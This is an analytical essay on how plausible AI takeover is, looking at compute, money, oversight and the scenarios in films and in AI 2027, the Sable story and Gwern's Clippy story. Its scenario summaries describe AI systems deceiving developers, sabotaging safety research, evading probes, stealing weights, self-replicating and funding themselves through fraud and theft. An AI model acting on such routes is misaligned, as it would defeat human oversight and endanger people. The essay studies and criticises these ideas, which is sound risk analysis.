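# How plausible AI takeover scenarios are, given the money, oversight failures and technical work they would need

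## What an AI takeover is and what it would require

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain so much power, against human wishes, that people can no longer take it back. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised a version of this worry early in the history of computing, and experts still disagree about how seriously to take it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It notes that some researchers find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them in time.

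That disagreement is partly about what a future AI system would try to do and partly about what it would be able to do. Software runs on chips that somebody owns and electricity that somebody pays for, and there are usually people who could switch it off. A takeover would have to overcome these obstacles, and how likely people think it is depends a good deal on how hard they think that would be.

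### Loss of control, extinction and misuse

Loss of control is a broader and milder idea than takeover. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, describes it in the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI ...". Such a situation can last an hour and affect only one company's servers.

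Bengio and colleagues define loss of control much more strictly. In their scenarios, AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary uses the slightly softer phrase "no clear path to regaining control". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI models working on their own with software tools) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The computer scientist Stuart Russell counted this as a loss of control, the Hindustan Times reported that November. It was not one by the stricter definition, because people stopped it. The looser definition is more useful for studying how a takeover might start, because it includes small events that end well.

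Control over an AI can fail to many degrees between a brief lapse and a takeover. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the security think tank IST, sets out warning levels from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms of control). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which can happen entirely inside the developer's own data centre. The essay *The Hugging Face Incident* includes a distinction by Samuel Hammond, who reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. A sovereign agent goes further, securing its own computing and money so that no single owner can switch it off. Even that is not a takeover, since a sovereign agent might be only a minor nuisance with a rented server and a small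 balance in cryptocurrency.

Takeover is also different from extinction, since people could lose power permanently and go on living. *'Warning shots' for AI*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this outcome permanent human disempowerment and says loss of control might lead to it.

Misuse differs from takeover because a person stays in charge. A government that uses obedient AI systems to crush its opponents has misused them, but people still hold the power, however bad the result. Bengio and colleagues therefore put malicious use and loss of control under separate headings, though the two can overlap a little. They note that somebody could deliberately design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe less human control would be good, and that some users who grow attached to AI systems may want to remove the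 systems' restrictions. Misuse could then become a takeover if the person who started it lost control of the system.

In a slower version, which the same report calls passive loss of control, people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. This fits the definition of takeover poorly, because nobody seizes anything and people may welcome each step. It is still relevant to the means of a takeover, because a society that has already handed its decisions to AI systems has also given them a great deal of access.

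### Compute, training, weights and agents

Compute is short for computing power. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in specialised chips and the hours they run. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for computer graphics.

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units in layers, and every connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. To train the model, the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A later stage, post-training, refines the result, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone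 who has that file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and the developer cannot recall afterwards.

Inference means running the finished model. Running one copy takes far less compute than training did, because training processed an enormous body of text and images, while a running copy processes only its current task. The difference has narrowed somewhat because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps on hard problems in mathematics or programming but uses more compute each time.

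A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To make an agent, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer where it can run commands, then let it carry out a task with many steps on its own. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Manus, a commercial agent that can search the web, develop software and buy things online. The development of agents is the important recent change for the question of takeover, because a system that can spend money and operate computers already has, on a small scale, some of the means a takeover would require.

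The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to the UN panel's preliminary report, cited in The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

### The five steps

For a takeover to happen, roughly the following has to be true:

1. A capable system exists.
2. It pursues aims that its developers reject.
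3. It gets computing power, money and access.
4. It goes unnoticed or unstopped for long enough.
5. It turns all this into power over people.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a shorter list of conditions. It says people could lose control of an AI system that has a goal in conflict with theirs, is able to act on that goal, and operates in an environment that allows it to. Bengio and colleagues list much the same three. The longer chain divides the environment into separate conditions because "environment" covers many different things when the outcome is power over a whole society rather than a server breach.

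A takeover requires every step to happen, so uncertainty about each one compounds. Suppose, for illustration, that the second step has happened and that each of the other four has a probability of one half given the steps before it. Takeover then has a probability of about 6 per cent. If each has a probability of nine tenths instead, the total is about 66 per cent. Modest disagreements about single steps can therefore produce large disagreements about takeover. Two things complicate this calculation. A more capable system would raise the odds at several steps at once, and developers run many systems, only one of which would have to complete every step.

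The second step has its own large literature. Researchers call a system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers or users, which can happen by accident. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. More worryingly, the UN panel found in September 2026 that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. How often this would produce a system with aims that favour a takeover is a hard and open question. Assuming that it does, the remaining question is what means the system would need to take over. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) takes a similar approach. It concentrates on outside factors, such as the setting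 in which people deploy AI systems, because researchers poorly understand the systems' capabilities and propensities.

For each of the other steps it helps to know who pays, who is watching and how long it takes.

**A capable system exists.** Developers and their investors pay to build it for ordinary commercial reasons. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities that loss of control would require. These overlap heavily with the abilities that make an agent a good employee, such as carrying out long plans and persuading people, but they also include deceiving people, evading monitors and copying itself to new machines. The developer's own staff do most of the monitoring, because outsiders see very little of the systems that companies use internally. Their tests have become less dependable because models now often recognise when they are being tested. A single pre-training run takes weeks or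 months, but abilities build up over several generations of models. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities but fell short of the level needed. Their evidence stops before December 2025, and the UN panel concluded nine months later that all three of its conditions had come together in a real system.

**Computing power, money and access.** The main question is who pays: the developer, which keeps running the system without knowing what it is doing; a customer or government that has bought it; the victim of a theft; or the AI itself, out of its earnings. Bengio and colleagues write that an AI system with access to cloud computing can create new computing resources or copy out its own weights, while a customer-service chatbot cannot. They also distinguish access from permissions, such as the authority to execute code, open accounts or make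 payments. A system that already has both can skip this step. One that starts with neither has to get past cloud companies and banks, which check their customers' identities, and at the end of 2025 models could not reliably pass such checks. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, two models, both now old, did well at tasks related to obtaining compute and less consistently at the other tasks that self-replication would involve.

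**Unnoticed or unstopped** covers two different failures, because people can notice a problem without being able to end it. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article on military uses, describes a hypothetical case in which an officer suspends an AI system's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms the order, but a second agent, to which the system had delegated the work, keeps issuing changes through another service. The article's test for control is whether accountable people can prevent, interrupt or contain such actions within the time the mission requires.

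Oversight here means the people, monitoring systems, rules and outside bodies that could notice and stop an AI's unwanted actions. The developer pays for most of it, and Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push companies to spend less on it when safeguards are expensive or slow. How much oversight is enough depends on how fast an AI could carry out its plan. A weekly review of the logs would be useless if the plan took an afternoon, but over five years the AI would have to survive audits, staff changes, security updates and its own replacement by newer models. The possibility of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI ever faster, has such weight in the debate because it would shorten the time people have to react.

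**Power over people** is the step with the least evidence. Controlling computers that run energy grids, financial systems or cloud platforms would give an AI some leverage, but it is far from obvious how much people would obey it. The AI might need human helpers, whom it would have to pay, persuade or threaten. It would also have lost most of its secrecy, with governments, armies and the public watching. Nobody has a good estimate of how long this step would take. The UN panel's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gives neither a probability nor a date even for severe loss of control, a less demanding outcome than takeover.

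### The cost of building and the cost of acting

Arguments about whether a takeover is affordable often conflate two costs. The cost of building is the money somebody spends to create a dangerous AI, and the cost of acting is the money that AI must then obtain to do anything.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That limits who can build one, but it doesn't limit what the system can do afterwards, because the developer has already paid. A model that has obtained its own weights needs only enough chips to run its copies, plus money for any services or people it uses. If the copies run unnoticed on the developer's machines, the developer pays for the chips as well.

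Latecomers can also build AI systems much more cheaply. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose fine-tuning by this method reportedly cost about $10,000, excluding pre-training. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push past the best current systems, but it can help dangerous abilities spread faster and more widely after someone else has paid to create them.

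The cost of acting depends on how many copies of the AI run and how much they reason. Ten thousand copies reasoning at length for a year would cost far more than one copy answering emails. If the AI tried to train a more capable successor, the cost of acting would also include training. High training costs may mean that only a very rich company could build such a system, but they don't protect against a system that company has already built. Low running costs, in turn, don't show that a small group with little money could have built the model.

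### Three views of the means

One view is that a small hidden project could be enough, because a dangerous AI may need far less compute and far fewer people than the leading developers now use.

Others think a takeover would not require secrecy, because developers and governments would give AI systems the chips, money and access in the hope of profit or military advantage.

Sceptics argue that an AI acting against human wishes would run short of money, or be stopped by people or institutions with the power to do so, long before it could rule anyone.

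## How takeovers in films differ from researchers' scenarios

Writers of AI takeover stories have to decide where the AI gets its computing power, money and access, or leave that unexplained. Three films and three written scenarios handle this differently.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States builds a defence computer inside the Rocky Mountains and puts it in charge of the country's nuclear missiles. In the Terminator series, which began in 1984, the company Cyberdyne Systems builds a military computer system, Skynet, that starts a nuclear war. In *Ex Machina* (2014), the founder of a search-engine company builds a humanlike robot, Ava, in his remote house, and she escapes. This is a loss of control but far from a takeover, since the film ends with a single robot at large in a city.

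The written scenarios come from people who work on AI risk or write about it. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models (Agent-1 to Agent-5) take over more and more of its research. It has two endings, and the AIs take over in the "race" ending. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a story about Sable, a model that the fictional company Galvanic tests overnight. SuperSummary's study guide to the book gives the full plot. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), a short story by the pseudonymous AI writer Gwern, runs from the first second of an experiment to the launch of the world's remaining nuclear missiles a month later.

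The Terminator films contradict one another, so the Skynet row below follows *Terminator 2* (1991).

| Story | Who pays | Computing power | People who build it | Time | How oversight fails | Unexplained step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | US government | One computer complex in a mountain | A government team under Charles Forbin | Control passes soon after the launch | The government gives it the missiles and no off switch | How a defence computer comes to want to rule |
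| *Terminator 2* | US military | A military defence system | A contractor with one key inventor | 25 days from launch to war | Operators reach for the plug too late | How it becomes self-aware |
| *Ex Machina* | The founder | An artificial brain in a robot's head | One man | About a week | The visitor who is testing Ava helps her escape | How one man invents it all |
| *AI 2027* | Investors, customers, governments | $200 billion of hardware in 2026 | Apparently about 3,000 | Control gone by the end of 2027, extinction in 2030 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using a suspect model | How that model gives its successor its own aims |
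| Sable | Galvanic, then theft, fraud and freelance work | 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours, then 2,000 after the escape | A company of unstated size | One night to go wrong, three years to superintelligence | Alarms miss a new form of reasoning | Why running on more machines makes it so much cleverer |
| Gwern's story | The researcher's employer, then stolen cryptocurrency | A one-day run, then a billion hacked devices | One researcher | About a month | The run is too small to report | A lucky improvement in the first hours |

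### Who pays in the films

The common complaint that this kind of fiction ignores budgets is largely fair to *Ex Machina*, although its founder, Nathan Bateman, is rich enough to buy any parts he likes. His search engine also gives him data that few others could get, and he collects more by secretly tapping the world's phones. But the film leaves out the other people the work would need. Bateman designs the mind, the artificial brain that runs it and the body by himself, while drinking heavily, and he has already built several earlier models. The film shows nobody else making the chips or fixing the bugs. It also never explains how Ava, who recharges from plates in the house, will manage in a city without them.

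The complaint fits *Colossus* much less well, because a superpower's government paid to build the machine before the film begins. Acting then costs Colossus almost nothing, since the government also supplied a power source, a fortified mountain and an arsenal. When Colossus wants something, it threatens to fire a missile and doesn't need to buy anything. It discovers a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and the two machines demand a link. When the governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles, and the governments restore it. Forbin's colleagues later try to disable the warheads during routine servicing, but Colossus notices.

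The politics of *Colossus* are easier to doubt than its finances, because it is unclear whether any government would build a weapons system that it could not turn off. In the film, the system has no off switch because an enemy or a traitor could use one too.

In *Terminator 2*, Congress passes a bill to fund Skynet after Cyberdyne has become the military's main computer supplier and its pilotless bombers have performed perfectly. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, takes over strategic defence from human officers, and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches the missiles. The film is much clearer about who paid for Skynet than about why it became self-aware. The key invention derives from a chip that an earlier robot brought back from the future, so nobody actually invented it. In *Terminator 3* (2003), Skynet has instead spread through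 ordinary civilian computers as a virus, and the military connects Skynet to the defence network to get rid of the virus.

The Terminator films are vaguer about the period after the war. Skynet has destroyed the economy that supplied its electricity and spare parts, yet automated factories build its robots for decades. All three written scenarios address this problem, and two cover it at length.

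Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), surveyed 300 works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear. One hope is that AI will give its owners power over other people, and the matching fear is that it will turn on its owners. *Colossus* and the Terminator films fit this pair closely. In them, a state builds a machine to dominate its rivals and ends up dominated by it. Such a story needs an owner with enormous power to lose, which may be why a government so often funds the machine.

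In *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021), Isabella Hermann argues that science fiction is drama for a human audience, not a forecast. To make the drama work, writers give AI a humanlike character or a will of its own, whatever the technology can do. On her account, criticising *Ex Machina* for leaving out the engineers would be a mistake, because the film is about men, women and power, and showing a staff of 3,000 would have spoiled it. She also thinks that reading such films literally distracts from what companies and governments already do with AI, such as surveillance and discrimination.

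That last objection also applies to the written scenarios, though they depend less on humanlike machines. In an aside in his story, Gwern grants with heavy irony that his AI has no consciousness and only "fake-plans" and "fake-learns", but adds that the deaths are real.

### What the written scenarios add

The first difference is that researchers' scenarios include numbers that films leave out. *AI 2027* describes a company, OpenBrain, whose hardware draws 6 gigawatts of power in 2026. The company spends $40 billion on compute that year and earns $35 billion, so it needs money from investors even before it pays salaries. It trains Agent-1 with about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times the figure the scenario gives for GPT-4. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and thinking about 50 times as fast.

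None of this costs Agent-4 anything. It stays in OpenBrain's data centres because, as long as it appears trustworthy, the company will keep giving it more responsibility, including the job of designing its successor, Agent-5. (In the Rogue Replication scenario, a variant by another writer, copies of Agent-2 escape and rent computers with the proceeds of ransomware.) In the race ending of AI 2027, after Agent-5 has won over officials and generals, the United States and China set up special economic zones for AI-run factories, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars, and well-paid human workers build what Agent-5 tells them to build. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. The two countries' AIs then make a secret bargain, and in 2030, when they no longer need human labour, they kill almost everyone. Skynet, by contrast, attacks before it has factories, and it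 is unclear how it gets them afterwards.

AI 2027 describes security failures in detail. In its scenario, Chinese spies steal the AI model Agent-2 in February 2027 using an insider's credentials. They copy about 4 per cent of the weights from each of around 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a large spike in network traffic, and the active part of the theft takes less than two hours.

Agent-4, on the other hand, is caught. Researchers find that adding random noise to it improves its performance on some safety research, almost as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Probes that read its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts of deception and takeover, but the probes are known for false alarms. Somebody leaks an internal memo about these concerns to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee with the company. The evidence is circumstantial and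 a Chinese rival is two months behind, so the committee votes 6–4 to carry on, and some quick fixes make the warning signs disappear. Films seldom show people noticing the problem and failing to stop it, as they do here. If the vote goes the other way, the scenario leads to its happier ending.

Sable has to escape from Galvanic's computers. In SuperSummary's account, Galvanic runs it on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to attack famous mathematical problems, and Sable spends most of that capacity improving its own thinking. It has no direct internet access, but it can influence its own training, because Galvanic will reinforce whatever thoughts led to correct answers. Sable therefore repeats certain thoughts while it proves a few modest theorems, and the engineers unknowingly train those thoughts into every later copy. When corporate customers start running the copies, the copies begin to coordinate.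 They steal the weights, an eight-terabyte file, and obtain 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of cryptocurrency theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity.

That is 1 per cent of the number Galvanic used for the test. In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, a rich company pays to build the AI, Sable, which then funds its own actions with a modest criminal income. Sable later earns legitimate wages too, by posing as a remote freelancer and using AI-generated video for interviews. It keeps humanity alive for a while because it needs workers. It designs a virus that gives people cancer, leaving the survivors dependent on AI-designed treatments, and robots gradually replace the dead.

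Gwern's story has the smallest beginning. A researcher needs an extra experiment for a paper, starts it and goes out to bars. In the story, an international agreement requires a month's notice and an ethics board's approval for any run above 50,000 petaflop-days, but his run is below that limit and needs neither. (A petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.) The limit is about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fifth of the GPT-4 figure in *AI 2027* and a thousandth of the Agent-1 figure. If Gwern is right that a run this small could be dangerous, a reporting rule based on compute would not cover it.

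After it escapes, Gwern's AI, which comes to think of itself as "Clippy", exploits a flaw in a new cryptocurrency and makes several hundred million dollars in a weekend. It spends $50 million an hour on cloud computing, so even $900 million would last only 18 hours. To get past identity checks and account limits, it uses stolen credentials and holds video calls with a synthetic face. The money is running out by the time it finds a flaw in the Linux operating system and takes control of a billion devices, whose owners pay for the electricity. Gwern recognises that his AI needs an income, but the one he gives it is hard to believe, since the AI finds two spectacular software flaws within three days and nobody stops the payments in time.

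His best passage on oversight is set in a national laboratory, where a carefully built AI detects the attack and explicitly tells the staff to push the big red button. The middle managers aren't authorized to do that, but they can check for a false alarm, so they rerun the whole analysis. While they wait, Clippy destroys the machine with hijacked drones.

### Where the written scenarios lean on an unexplained step

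Despite their figures, each of these stories has a point where the author stops explaining. Gwern is the most open about his. In the first hours, the experiment makes "a subtly better choice than usual", and he offers half a dozen possible causes, including a fixed memory error and luck. The researchers in the story had expected such an ability only from models at least 100 times larger. This makes the plot less plausible, because if a small run can gain the ability by luck, the many larger runs before it had better chances, and the disaster would probably have happened already. Gwern mentions an earlier incident with another AI, which partly answers the objection, but he doesn't explain how the world survived it.

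The Sable story relies on a convenient invention, a training method that makes the model cleverer the more machines it runs on. The book compares the result to 200,000 brains that share their memories. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains why the makers of a 40-minute video version removed it. Their Sable runs as many separate copies, reasons in ordinary text and adjusts its own weights, much as a stronger version of current models might. They wanted to show that the danger doesn't need a major breakthrough, and didn't mean the change as a criticism of the book. The plot still works without the invention, but it now depends on the assumption that current methods will produce such a capable model.

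In both *AI 2027* and the Sable story, an AI that wants to build a better AI faces its own version of the alignment problem, since the successor might not share its aims. Sable is stuck on this for three years, until it understands its own workings well enough to rewrite itself. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 solves it between September and November 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "This is a difficult technical problem, but Agent-4 is up to the challenge." They partly explain its success by giving it 300,000 fast researchers and sketching a route from understanding tiny networks to taking apart larger ones. Still, the two timelines differ widely, and neither is based on a measurement.

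Yudkowsky and Soares did not mean their Sable scenario as an estimate either. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible course from among the plausible ones, and that Galvanic could have just told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Elsewhere on the site, they say they chose the whole setup because it is plausible and easy to write.

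*Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls the fictional company's carelessness "one of the weakest points in the story", because a company frightened enough to stop at the first warning signs would have prevented everything that follows. It predicts that real companies will be even less careful. It also argues that a more careful company would only delay the escape until somebody built a smarter AI, unless humanity stopped developing AI altogether.

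Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stand by the ending of the Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but not its details. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes the Sable chapters as a specific science-fiction story with appropriate caveats, and the book's coda says much the same. The coda compares humanity to a person playing Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. You can't predict its moves, but you can predict that you will lose. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks that refuting one plot twist refutes the argument, but it is weaker as an answer about resources. Chess players start with equal pieces, and a strong human can beat the best program if the program starts with enough of its pieces missing. The stories were supposed to help us judge what resources an AI would start with and whether it could get more.

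### The dates in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues treated detail differently. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from more than 100 people and published dates so that others could check them. In the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific hypotheses has value even when each one is unlikely. A reader should therefore not take the full sequence of events as a high-probability forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their guesses for 2025 and 2026 much better grounded than what follows, and think that the leap in 2027 from an AI that is a good research engineer to one that surpasses all humans at all tasks could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

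The most important date in "AI 2027" is March 2027, when OpenBrain gets a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but faster and more cheaply. "AI 2027" bases this date on METR's measurements of the length of task that AI models can complete. That length had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. The scenario projects that if the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80 per cent reliability.

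The best-known technical criticism is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a physicist who writes as titotal. In one version of the forecasting model, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, the one after that 3.24, and infinitely many doublings take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total. The curve reaches infinity in a little over three years wherever it starts, so starting with a much weaker AI would hardly change the date. Titotal argued that the data gave little support for such a curve, and that the forecasters had presented their forecast with a graph that didn't come from their model.

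Lifland replied in detail, accepting several of the errors and defending the attempt to forecast with an imperfect model. The team then made corrections on the *AI 2027* page. In July 2025 they announced changes that made their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later, though they still considered 2027 a serious possibility. In December they replaced the faulty graph with a trajectory the model had produced. They had also added a note in November explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work), and that their medians were somewhat later. Critics who accused them of hiding this were a little unfair, since Kokotajlo and Lifland had already said so in the first footnote, although few people read footnotes and the title gives 2027 as the date.

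Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that pace, the superhuman coder would arrive about 35 months after publication instead of 23, in the spring of 2028. Being a year out is respectable for a forecast that many readers had dismissed as science fiction. But the grading covers the easier predictions, about spending, benchmarks and the usefulness of agents, which the authors had mostly extrapolated from existing trends. Nothing that happened in 2025 could test whether a company would keep using a model it had caught sabotaging its research, or whether two governments would let that model's successor run their factories.

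## The view that a small hidden project could be enough

*AI 2027* and the Sable story both begin in a company with enormous data centres. Before large language models (LLMs, which learn mainly from huge amounts of text) came to dominate AI, many people who worried about a takeover imagined that a few researchers with a few computers would secretly find a better way to build AI. If that is possible, the cost of building a dangerous AI is hardly an obstacle, and outsiders would have very little to notice.

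### A brain in a box in a basement

Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this view in a blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, describes the main question as whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which also includes a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

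In 2011 Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe his scenario. A programming team finds some deep insights, combines them with published research and works in its basement until it has an AI that can reprogram itself. The AI then improves so fast that no one else can keep up. He expected a single system to do this because AI programs of the time could hardly share what they had learned. Two programs with different designs would store even the concept of an apple differently, so an AI could improve its own code far more easily than it could pass the improvement on.

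Yudkowsky thought his argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two years rather than days. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after the first year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied, "Keeping security for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of."

Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is about the returns an AI would get from using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. He expected them to be high, partly because he thought human brains and institutions were so inefficient that an AI could soon do AI research much better than people.

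In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom added a second kind of secrecy, in which the AI hides its abilities from its own developers. In his scenario, researchers build an AI that becomes better than they are at AI research and improves itself. It then prepares covertly, making plans and, if they have confined it, behaving cooperatively while it looks for a way out. It acts openly only when it is strong enough not to need secrecy. In a basement project, the AI would have to fool only the handful of people who knew it existed.

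Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, gives a detailed recent version of the argument, although he says most AI safety researchers consider such scenarios extremely unlikely or already refuted. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is more or less a single learning algorithm, running in about 100 million similar units, and nobody knows how it works. People used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with the African savannah where their brains evolved. Byrnes concludes that there is a powerful way of learning that AI developers haven't found, and that they make up for its absence in LLMs with huge amounts of compute and engineering. Once somebody finds it, he expects superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task) to follow with "shockingly little compute, shockingly little effort, and in shockingly little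 time".

Byrnes estimates that training from scratch would take about one gaming GPU, although he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips. Once the method did anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence would take only another 0 to 30 person-years of research, over 0 to 2 years. By his reading, *AI 2027* has millions of person-years of research over the same gap. In his scenario, the AI doesn't need to improve itself along the way, because its human developers would finish the design and could then make it bigger, run it faster and copy it.

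The low cost would also mean that far fewer people might notice the project. A team that doesn't need more chips doesn't need investors or early customers, so Byrnes expects no product before superintelligence and perhaps little use of the AI even within the team. Once the method became known, tens of thousands of groups could use it, and a government that inspected every giant data centre would miss them. He guesses that the method will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but admits that nobody knows. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff* took place after the coding tool Claude Code had surprised the interviewer with how capable it had become, and Byrnes still described the next generation of AI as qualitatively different.

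### How much compute a brain is worth

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single leading AI chip draws several hundred. General intelligence therefore doesn't require much power, and current AI methods may be very wasteful.

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) a second a computer would need to do what a brain does. One of his methods is to count the signals that cross the connections between neurons each second, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, and allow between 1 and 100 operations for each, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. His central estimate was about 10¹⁵, roughly what one modern AI chip can do.

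At Carlsmith's central estimate, a person's brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years (about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds). That is around 1/500 of a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the scale of the largest runs in 2025.

Others use lower figures. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP. He says that much compute cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 in 2030. Byrnes himself expects the new method to need a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022, and he gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. The table applies the commenter's 2025 price to each figure and assumes ten chips, each running at a constant 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which is faster than chips average in real training runs.

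| Training run | FLOP | Time on ten chips | Cost at the 2025 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for the new method | 2 × 10²² | 23 days | $13,000 |
| Human lifetime, commenter's figure | 3 × 10²³ | 1 year | $200,000 |
| Thirty years at Carlsmith's central estimate | 10²⁴ | 3 years | $670,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 63 years | $13 million |
| A very large run of 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,600 years | $330 million |

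The argument depends heavily on how much computing power is needed, which nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand. The hardware for Byrnes's figure would fit in a basement. Carlsmith's central estimate would take about a thousand chips to finish in two weeks, which is too many to keep under a desk but few enough for a start-up to rent. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, thirty years of computation would total 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a fifth of the largest run in the table, and too much for a small project.

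The amount of arithmetic may also be the wrong measure. Another commenter argued that the real limit is how fast a machine can move data between its parts, and gave a figure of 5,000 GPUs for one brain. The objection is reasonable, but the figure is weak evidence because he got it from an AI model and admitted he hadn't checked it.

Even a perfect estimate of the brain's speed would only tell us how much hardware someone would need if they already had the right software, which nobody has. Byrnes himself writes that dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and that the simulations based on them are toys.

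The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP also leaves out evolution, which produced the rules by which a baby's brain learns. Yudkowsky thinks these rules must take fairly little information to specify. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, of which he takes at least 90 per cent to be junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to build the whole body. Evolution is also extremely slow, adding about one bit of information per generation by one estimate he cites, so people might well find such rules faster.

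But a small design can still be very hard to find. Byrnes compares the search to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics that carries a $1 million prize and may have a short, elegant proof. The comparison is a good answer to the objection that somebody would already have found a better method if one existed, but it is also a reason to doubt that a small team will find one soon.

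The $670,000 in the table also leaves out failed runs, since it pays for one training run that works the first time. A thousand failed runs of the same size would cost $670 million, which is more like the budget of a leading AI company. Researchers would try their ideas on small models first, but an idea that works in a small model doesn't always work in a large one. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years also covers only the work after the method is already doing something impressive. He says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex, so the last team could be small only because many others had done the earlier work.

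### One insight or thousands

Hanson's main objection was that a mind's ability comes mostly from content, meaning the knowledge, routines and tricks it has accumulated. Yudkowsky thought it came mostly from architecture, the mind's basic design. If Hanson is right, a team with a brilliant new design would still have an AI that knew almost nothing, competing with a world that had been collecting content for thousands of years.

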